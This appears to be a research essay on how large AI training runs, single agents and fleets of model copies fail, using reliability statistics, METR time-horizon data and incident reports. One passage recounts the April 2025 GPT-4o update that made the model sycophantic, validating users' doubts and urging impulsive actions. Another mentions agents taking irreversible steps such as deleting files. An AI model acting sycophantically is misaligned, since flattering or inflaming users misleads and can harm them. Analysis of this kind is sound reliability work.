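The largest training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculations, with eight in a typical server. Most of these runs are synchronous, meaning that all the GPUs take each step together. Each GPU works on its own share of the data and the model, then they combine their gradients before changing any parameters. If one GPU fails, its share of the gradient is missing, and often part of the model too, because a large model doesn't fit on one GPU. The other GPUs wait until a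 timer runs out, and then the whole job stops.

To resume training, the operator has to replace the faulty server, reconnect all the GPUs, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps taken since it was saved. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, timed this process at Meta. Connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for an ordinary step.

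### Interruptions on 32,000 GPUs

Meta's engineers also tracked a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, or about once every two and a half hours, and spent 95–97% of its time training. Each interruption therefore took up roughly 5 to 8 minutes.

Hardware caused 78% of the 678 interruptions. The most common source was the high-bandwidth memory attached to the GPUs, with 23%, followed by devices on the PCIe links inside the servers, with 18%. Communication timeouts accounted for 9%, and faulty GPU calculations and software bugs for about 7% each. This ranking changes over time. Faulty GPU calculations were the top cause until the engineers dealt with specific defects and isolated bad GPUs more aggressively. PCIe device problems were negligible in the previous version of the job.

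### Eighteen minutes or fifty

If servers fail independently, a run on twice as many servers fails twice as often. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues confirmed this on two Meta clusters for jobs with 32 to about 4,000 GPUs (*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, 2024). On the larger cluster, jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran an average of 7.9 hours before a failure.

Salpekar and colleagues say that failures on 100,000 GPUs occur 18 minutes apart, but their own rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day gives about 50 minutes. They don't explain the difference, and they call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. The 18-minute figure most likely comes from RSC-1, which has older GPUs and is the larger of the clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied. Its rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day gives 18 minutes on 98,304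 GPUs, the size of Meta's largest test.

Other clusters fall in between. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 newer GPUs. The table converts each rate to the size of Meta's test.

| Cluster | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures on 98,304 GPUs |
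|---|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 51 minutes |
| Meta, RSC-2 | 2.34 | 50 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 3.8 | 31 minutes |
| Lablup | 4.9 | 24 minutes |
| Meta, RSC-1 | 6.50 | 18 minutes |

The sources define failures differently, so small differences between their failure rates mean little. But RSC-1 and RSC-2 have the same design and owner, and their rates still differ almost threefold. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that the work on RSC-1 may use its GPUs more heavily. A forecast for 100,000 GPUs is therefore uncertain by about a factor of three, even if the scaling rule is exact.

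### Restarting one replica

Recovery takes about 10 minutes at this scale. With failures 18 minutes apart, a synchronous run would train for 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. With failures 50 minutes apart, it would train 80% of the time.

Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,304 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192 to lose less time to failures. Each group, called a replica, holds a complete copy of the model and trains on different data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the other 11 keep training. The restarted replica copies the current state from a healthy one while the others take their next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, so the combined update leaves all 12 replicas identical.

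By their estimate, the whole run stands still for about 3 minutes per failure. It then trains at 11/12 of its usual speed for 7 minutes and at full speed for 8, which is equivalent to 14.4 minutes of full-speed training in every 18, or 80%. (The formula in the paper has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

The 3-minute figure is partly a forecast. In the only full-scale test, training stopped for about 3 minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it came back. The engineers traced about half of the first delay to two problems in their own software, which they expect to have solved. With the measured delays, the run would have trained for about 72% of the time. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, repeatedly removing and restoring replicas made no clear difference to the quality of the finished models.

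### How often to save

After an interruption, a synchronous run also has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save takes time. The Young–Daly rule estimates the checkpoint interval that minimizes the total time lost.

Let c be the time one save takes, M the mean time between failures, and t the time between saves. Saving takes up a fraction c/t of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys t/2 of work, so repeated work takes up a fraction t/(2M). The total loss is

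c/t + t/(2M)

A longer t makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

t = √(2cM)

If a save takes 10 seconds and failures come 18 minutes apart, t is √(2 × 10 × 1,080), or 147 seconds. The run then spends 6.8% of its time saving and 6.8% repeating work, plus restart time. Saving half as often, or twice as often, would raise the combined loss only from 13.6% to 17%, so the exact interval matters little.

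Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* derives the same rule and applies it to the largest Llama 3.1 model. With a save time of 2.5 seconds, the best interval between saves was about 4 minutes, and saving and recovery took about 2.1% of the run.

The rule does not account for long restarts. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that does, and with a 10-minute restart it gives an interval of about 3.2 minutes instead of 2.4. The interval is longer because repeated work matters less when restarting already takes up much of the time between failures.

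Some developers have reduced the overhead of saving so much that they barely need the rule. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports saving after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. ByteDance places the backup copies so that no single expected failure can destroy both the working state and its backup. Meta's replicas back each other up in a similar way, so the run writes to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If all 12 replicas stopped at once, the run could therefore lose half an hour of work.

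### Why only the average cost matters

Like a rollback after a loss spike, a hardware failure erases only a run's recent work. With a save every 2.4 minutes and a 10-minute restart, even a badly timed failure delays the run by about 12 minutes, whether it happens on day 2 or day 60.

If each failure instead destroyed 1% of all progress so far, like the fixed-fraction losses in Lande's model, a run that gained 8 minutes between failures would stop advancing at about 800 minutes, or 13 hours. At that point, each failure would destroy the 8 minutes gained since the previous one. With checkpoints, the same run keeps advancing for as long as it continues.

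The total time lost is also easy to predict. A 60-day run with independent failures every 18 minutes on average would have about 4,800 of them, rarely varying by more than 3%. Each failure is a sudden shock, but there are so many, and each wastes so little time, that together they delay the run about as much as a small, steady reduction in speed would.

Checkpoints alone are not enough when failures come faster than the run can restart. Lee and colleagues simulated a cluster of 600,000 GPUs with a failure every 5 minutes and restarts that take an hour. A run that relied only on checkpoints completed just a few steps in the time other methods took to finish training. If the failures are a Poisson process, the chance of getting through an hour without one is exp(−12), or about one in 160,000. The run resembles a population whose long-run growth rate is negative, and saving more often would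 not help.

Lee and colleagues assign each batch of data to several groups of GPUs, which compute the extra copies only when other groups have failed. In their simulations, training this way took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times for the best runs that always computed every copy.

### Failures without an error message

A checkpoint limits the loss only if someone notices the failure. Wan and colleagues divide failures at ByteDance into explicit ones, which produce a clear error message, and implicit ones, which don't. Over three months, their system identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures across all the company's language-model training. Engineers usually detect an explicit failure within about a minute and find the faulty machine in 2 to 15 minutes.

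Most implicit failures were hangs, in which the job stops making progress but doesn't crash. A hung job may write nothing to its logs until communication times out, which can take 30 or 60 minutes. In one case the engineers took more than an hour and a half to find the cause.

A faulty part can also slow a run without stopping it. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and say slowdowns from faulty hardware can last much longer. Because the GPUs wait for each other at every step, one slow connection can hold up the whole run. A run at half speed for 72 minutes loses 36 minutes of training, more than three times as much as it would lose to a 10-minute restart.

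### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. One corrupted gradient can enter the combined update and change the model on every GPU. The next checkpoint then stores the damage, so restarting from it brings the damage back.

The loss now depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. If it begins on day 20 and the engineers discover it on day 30, removing its effects means losing ten days of training, provided they still have a checkpoint from day 20. Saving every two minutes does not reduce that loss. In the worst case, a run can lose nearly all its progress to a fault that starts early and is discovered only at the end. The loss is no longer capped and grows with the progress made, as in the ecological models.

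Of the 678 interruptions Meta recorded, 37 came from numerical errors, including silent corruption. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and found the fault there.

All 37 interruptions were traced to seven faulty servers, which caused about five each on average. If the errors had occurred independently across about 4,000 servers, there would have been an 85% chance that no server had more than one.

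In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated lasting defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded the errors that would get past its built-in checks. They then injected similar errors into 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. In each run, one of the 16 GPUs was faulty.

Depending on the number format, 57–76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. Some of the others ended far higher. In runs that used the 16-bit format FP16 and had a fault at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but 5% of the runs ended above 192. Faults in at most 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. Early faults did more harm than late ones.

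Some runs had loss spikes and recovered, while others spiked and then steadily got worse. In a third pattern, which Tyagi and colleagues call silent degradation, the loss settled above its normal level without an obvious sign of a fault. In the fourth, gradual drift, the loss looked normal while the parameters moved further and further from those of a healthy run. These models still did worse than healthy ones on two language tests. The standard safeguard checks for results that are not valid numbers, so it can miss both silent degradation and gradual drift.

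These faults introduced small, systematic errors that accumulated over many steps, whereas random errors would have partly cancelled out. The resulting gradual drift is neither a shock nor noise in the ecological sense. The experiments may exaggerate the danger to large runs, because averaging across GPUs dilutes some of the errors from a faulty GPU, and does so far more with 100,000 GPUs than with 16. The models were also small, with at most 355 million parameters.

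### Waiting times between failures

If the servers in a large cluster fail independently and at a steady rate, the times between failures across the cluster should be roughly exponential. This holds even if the times between failures of individual servers are not exponential, because when many servers each fail rarely, their combined failures approximate a Poisson process.

Over 11 months, the 30-day average failure rate on RSC-1 ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. With 2,000 servers in use, that is 150 to 1,050 failures a month. A constant rate of 6.50 would give 390 a month, and chance would typically move that number by only about 20. Kokolis and colleagues linked the changes to a driver bug, a burst of network failures on a few servers, and new health checks, some of which revealed problems that had probably existed all along. At the same rates, a cluster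 of 98,304 GPUs would have a failure every 7 to 47 minutes.

Some servers also fail repeatedly. *AIReSim* (2026) distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which it describes as increasingly common in operating clusters. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemon nodes", servers that kept causing failures while passing the usual health checks. Those on RSC-1 made up only 1.2% of that cluster. After engineers started detecting and removing lemon nodes, the failure rate of jobs with at least 512 GPUs dropped from 14% to 4%. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a Meta job on 8,000 GPUs that restarted repeatedly until operators isolated one faulty server.

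Lablup found a similar concentration, with three of 63 servers accounting for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, though some exclusions were precautions or responses to slow running. Automatic restarts can also distort the measured time between failures. Lablup's system retried failed jobs after a median of 11 minutes, and 12 series of retries produced 73 attempts. Counting each attempt as a separate failure would give regular gaps of about 11 minutes, which reflect the retry schedule rather than how often hardware breaks.

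Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the exponential waiting times in their simulations with a Weibull distribution, using a shape parameter of 0.78 from a 2009 study. A shape of 1 gives the exponential distribution, while at lower values the hazard is highest just after a failure and then falls. With a mean of 18 minutes, the chance of another failure within one minute is about 11%, compared with 5% for an exponential distribution, and the chance of a gap longer than 90 minutes is 2.0%, compared with 0.7%. The distribution's tail is only mildly heavy, far from a power law.

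Such bunching can help or harm a run. Meta implicitly assumed evenly spaced failures in calculating its figure of 44%. If failures are a Poisson process and each one starts a new 10-minute recovery, a synchronous run is training whenever there has been no failure in the last 10 minutes, which is exp(−10/18), or 57%, of the time. This is higher than 44% because several failures can share one recovery. But failures in quick succession can use up spare copies. When Lee and colleagues gave their simulated runs few spares, the runs restarted more often than a model with exponential waiting times predicted.

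### Repair times

Repairs take minutes to days. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes in a simulation that software problems take 3 hours to fix and hardware problems take 3 to 5 days. At Lablup, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when the system recovered automatically and 3.3 hours when people had to step in. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that removing a server from service and rebooting it could take up to 48 hours on Delta, a cluster with A100 and H100 GPUs. The paper also advises operators to watch for the few errors that last unusually long, because they waste the most GPU time.

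A wide range alone doesn't prove a heavy tail. If 22% of repairs took 3 hours and 78% took 5 days, the longest would be 40 times as long as the shortest, but there would be no tail beyond 5 days.

The distribution of repair times also matters less when a run has spare servers, because it doesn't have to wait for repairs. If failures are a Poisson process, the average number of servers under repair is the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time, however much individual repair times vary. If 78% of failures need a 5-day hardware repair, a run on 98,304 GPUs would have about 110 of its 12,288 servers under repair at Meta's rate of 2.3 failures per thousand server-days, and about 310 at the RSC-1 rate. Very long repairs therefore increase the number of spares needed but don't stop the run.

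Slow diagnosis can delay recovery, because the operator can't replace a faulty server without knowing which one it is. Meta's investigations of numerical errors lasted from several hours to several days, and ByteDance needed more than 8 hours of stress tests to find the GPUs behind one case of silent corruption. When Wan and colleagues' system can't quickly identify the faulty machine, it removes the whole group of suspect machines, including healthy ones, and restarts without them. Over three months, one ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training.

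## How single agents fail on long tasks

A training run usually loses a few minutes of work to a hardware fault, because it can return to a checkpoint. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file in the second hour of a task may never finish the task. Agents could also fail gradually, through small mistakes that do little harm alone but add up. These two kinds of failure lead to different success rates as tasks get longer.

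### One fatal error or ten small ones

Suppose a single error is fatal and the hazard rate h is constant. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−ht) = 2^(−t/H)

The half-life, H = 0.693/h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks completes 81% of two-hour tasks.

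Suppose instead that small errors arrive at a constant rate and the task fails at the tenth. Ten errors take time to accumulate, so early failure is very unlikely and the hazard rises later. If this agent and the constant-hazard agent each complete half of all ten-hour tasks, the constant-hazard agent fails 6.7% of one-hour tasks, while the error-accumulating agent fails about one in 12 million. On 20-hour tasks, the constant-hazard agent succeeds 25% of the time and the error-accumulating agent 0.7%.

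### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against task length:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β)

Here H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is H × (1/4)^(1/β), which is H/4 if β is 1.

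Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard explains these results just as well. Ord used data from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's graphs for six models and compared the fits by eye. The exponential curves fitted better than METR's for some models and worse for others, but needed one parameter instead of two. Ord suggested that a long task consists of many steps, and that failing any one of them fails the task.

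People's success rates did not fit a constant hazard. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also noted that the graph combined people of different ability.

### From 50% to 99% success

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, where a 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 27-hour 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 8.7-hour tasks (27 × ln 0.8/ln 0.5) and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. If the agent instead failed at its tenth small error, with the same 50% horizon, it would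 succeed 80% of the time on 20-hour tasks and 99% of the time on 11-hour tasks.

For earlier models, the 80% horizons that METR read off its fitted curves were shorter than either model of failure predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | 80% horizon if the tenth error is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |
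| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | 3.9 hours | 9 hours |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays the GPT-5 figures from METR's report on the model. METR's original paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google far below estimates extrapolated from METR's data.

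Part of the gap comes from how METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the whole curve flatter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test that counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the discrepancy for this model depends on a few failures at very short tasks.

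### A hazard that seems to fall

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant hazard. The reason was a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k is the shape parameter. As with the gaps between hardware failures, a k below 1 means the hazard falls over time. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and for people k was about 0.37. The table shows the three hazard shapes applied to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

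| Hazard | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 54-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (tenth error is fatal) | 20 hours | 11.5 hours | 0.7% |
| Constant | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 25% |
| Falling (Weibull, k = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 35% |

The values in the 99% column are uncertain. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

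### What task length measures

The "hours" in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A hazard per human hour is therefore different from the chance of failure per hour of operation, and an operator can't use it to decide how long to leave an agent unsupervised.

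Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 human minutes. If the risk of failure per human minute were constant, an agent that completed 98% of two-minute tasks would complete only 74% of 30-minute ones.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error would move the 50% and 80% horizons together without changing the shape of the curve, but random errors in the times of individual tasks flatten the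 curve, which makes the hazard appear to fall.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Average success across tasks can also show a falling hazard when the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Average success is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on 20-hour tasks. It drops by 25 points in the first hour but by only 3 between 10 and 20 hours, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 10 hours and the remaining decline comes almost entirely from the easy ones.

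Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever β is 1 or less, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, or from tasks with rising hazards. In a simulation with constant hazards and varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, close to the values that had persuaded Ord.

METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty, even at the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, six independent runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks.

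Repeated runs of the same task help separate differences in hazard between tasks from changes in hazard during a task. If the hazard stays constant during each task, two runs both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. In METR's newer data, ten models had a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. For the median model in this group, two successes were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao's 95% intervals excluded a constant hazard for nine of the ten models, but for none of them when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard.

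I would not draw strong conclusions from the nine-out-of-ten figure, because the method assumes that long tasks start out no harder than short ones.

METR's data can't be used to test that assumption, because each task has only one length. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, the success rate falls faster with length than it otherwise would, so the hazard appears to rise during a task even when it doesn't.

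### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption by giving chains of arithmetic to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each problem consisted of a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At every step, the model had to multiply the current value by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. The 24-step version of each problem was the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. The model attempted 100 problems eight times at each length.

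Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The effect reappeared in three more experiments with new problems. The largest difference, 31.5 percentage points, came from a second model, gpt-oss-20b, on tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, since most of the loss remained when Qwen3-8B received the long lists but had to give only the first 24 values.

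The hazard also rose within runs. If it were constant, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. The success rate in the first experiment was about 50 percentage points lower than that. But when Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. This works like a checkpoint, although someone has to know that the saved value is correct. The improvement may have come from the shorter lists or from the absence of the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment didn't test these separately.

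In these chains, one wrong value normally makes every later value wrong, so a single error is fatal. The hazard still rises, so a rising hazard does not by itself show that small errors have accumulated. The experiments used small models and simple arithmetic, so agents that write software may behave differently.

### Repairing mistakes during a task

A constant hazard can be consistent with good recovery from mistakes, although Ord took it as a sign that agents recover poorly. A half-life of 27 hours corresponds to an average of one fatal error per 39 hours of human work. An agent could reach that rate by making a serious mistake every 39 hours and repairing none, or by making one every 3.9 hours and repairing 90%. The hazard is constant in both cases. If the second agent repaired 95%, its half-life would double to 54 hours even if it made mistakes just as often.

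Repair matters even more when an agent fails only after errors accumulate. If small errors arrive once an hour and the agent repairs none, the tenth comes after ten hours on average. If it repairs each error after an average of two hours, it usually has about two unrepaired errors at a time, and ten are first present at once after about 6,800 hours on average. After the first few hours, the hazard is also practically constant, as it is for an established population that regrows after losses. A constant hazard can therefore come from single fatal errors or from small errors that the agent keeps repairing.

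There is some direct evidence that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's researchers read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat an action that had failed, while the later model was much more likely to adapt. Agents still struggled in environments that gave them no clear feedback, where mistakes are harder to notice.

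### Errors that differ from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether a model makes the same errors each time it attempts a task. They split the average squared error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent's code fails a test in 30% of runs, and each failure counts as an error of 1. The average error is 0.30, the squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09, and the variance is the remaining 0.21. Variance makes up 70% of the error, a share that Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence.

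Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Because these questions were also harder, the researchers then compared runs of the same task. Runs with more reasoning or actions than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their average scores were similar.

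Small random errors that build up over a run could explain this, and Hägele and colleagues note that variance typically accumulates unless something corrects it. But a single fatal error at a random moment would also make results differ from run to run, and longer runs have more chances for one to occur. Hägele and colleagues did not test which mechanism was responsible.

Combining answers reduces this kind of error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten removed about 90% of it, but bias did not change. An agent usually can't average its actions this way once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

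Retrying a task from the beginning has a similar limit. If every task had a 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed on 87.5% of tasks. For GPT-5, that figure would be only about 63%, assuming a 50% chance on the third of tasks where its results are mixed, because retrying doesn't help with the third it always fails.

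## Shared failures across many copies of a model

If an agent always fails a task, retrying won't help, and neither will giving it to ten more copies of the same model. Animals in a herd differ in age, strength and shelter, so a few usually survive a hard winter. By contrast, copies of a model have identical weights, and they usually also share a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), receive updates at about the same time, and depend on the same data centres and networks. A fault in any of these can affect thousands of copies at once.

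### Correlation and the failed fraction

Suppose each of N copies fails on a given day with probability p, and the correlation between the failures of any two copies is ρ. At a correlation of 0, one copy's failure has no bearing on another's, and at 1 they always fail together. The fraction of copies that fail averages p and has a variance of

p(1 − p) × (1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N))

The 1/N term shrinks as the fleet grows, which is why large groups of independent units are predictable. The other term doesn't shrink, so the variance tends to ρp(1 − p) instead of zero.

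If each of 10,000 copies has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of 100 fail per day. If the correlation between copies' failures, ρ, is 0, the standard deviation is 10 copies, and a day with more than 150 failures practically never happens. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 315 copies. The fraction that fails then varies as much as it would for ten independent copies, and adding a million more copies would hardly change that.

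The correlation between pairs of copies doesn't determine how many fail on the worst day. Lagos and Ávila found the same for redundant equipment. For example, two fleets of 10,000 copies can both have a p of 1% and a ρ of 0.1. In the first, copies fail independently on 90% of days and either all fail or all survive on the rest, so all 10,000 fail on one day in 1,000. In the second, no copy fails on about ten days out of eleven, and about 1,090 fail on the eleventh. An operator who can cope with 2,000 failures is safe only with the second fleet.

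ρ also depends on what the copies are doing. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours and never solved another third. Assuming it had a 50% chance on each of the rest, the results of two copies working on the same randomly chosen task would have a correlation of about 0.67. Copies working on unrelated tasks would have a much lower correlation, until something affects all of their tasks together.

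### Three documented events

OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have each described a failure that affected many copies. The table uses OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission.

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August–September 2025 | Waymo, December 20, 2025 |
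|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Update trained with new reward signals | Routing error and two faults on one type of chip | Power cut that darkened traffic lights |
| Share affected | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT | Routing error: 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at the peak | Unknown share of the 829 cars in the area |
| Time to detection | About 3 days | About 4 weeks for the routing error | About 5 hours from the first dark signals to the surge in requests for help |
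| Time to recovery | About 5 days | 30 days to the routing fix, 44 until it was in place everywhere | Next day in most of the area |

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It tried to please users, including by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

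The GPT-4o update shifted every copy's answers in the same direction. All the copies kept working, so a count of running copies would not have revealed the problem. Hägele and colleagues, writing about single agents, call this kind of error "bias", and it doesn't average out over any number of conversations.

The Claude faults were in the serving infrastructure rather than the weights, so they affected only some requests. The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 then sharply increased the misrouting. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the errors were concentrated on particular users. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted, while on Amazon's platform the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded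 0.18%.

The other two faults arose in late August on servers with Google's TPU chips. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes excluded the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this last fault until engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Three overlapping faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the decline looked like random variation in quality. Shared shocks can therefore look like steady noise to the people looking for them. Detailed user reports helped isolate the faults, according to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's official incident record. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes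 a similar case that year, when three unrelated product changes caused six weeks of complaints about Claude Code.

Published recovery times can leave out this unnoticed period. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes standard terms for incidents in which output goes wrong without an error message. The intervals it defines start when someone responsible receives information about the problem, so they would leave out most of the first Claude fault.

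No individual Waymo car was faulty in San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than the remote staff could handle them, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

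A queue like this can fail abruptly. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. Cars hardly wait if 90 requests arrive each minute, but if 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, a car that asks for help joins a queue of 600 and waits six minutes. Each car's chance of getting stuck depends on how many others are asking for help, so a larger fleet with the same staff is more likely to stall.

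Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and says the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars.

The city's account is less favourable than Waymo's. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, more than three and a half hours before the company suspended service. The city could not judge how serious most of the stops were, because Waymo has kept their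 durations confidential.

### Errors shared by different models

Using several models should make failures more independent if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

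Models from the same company agreed more often in both sets, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

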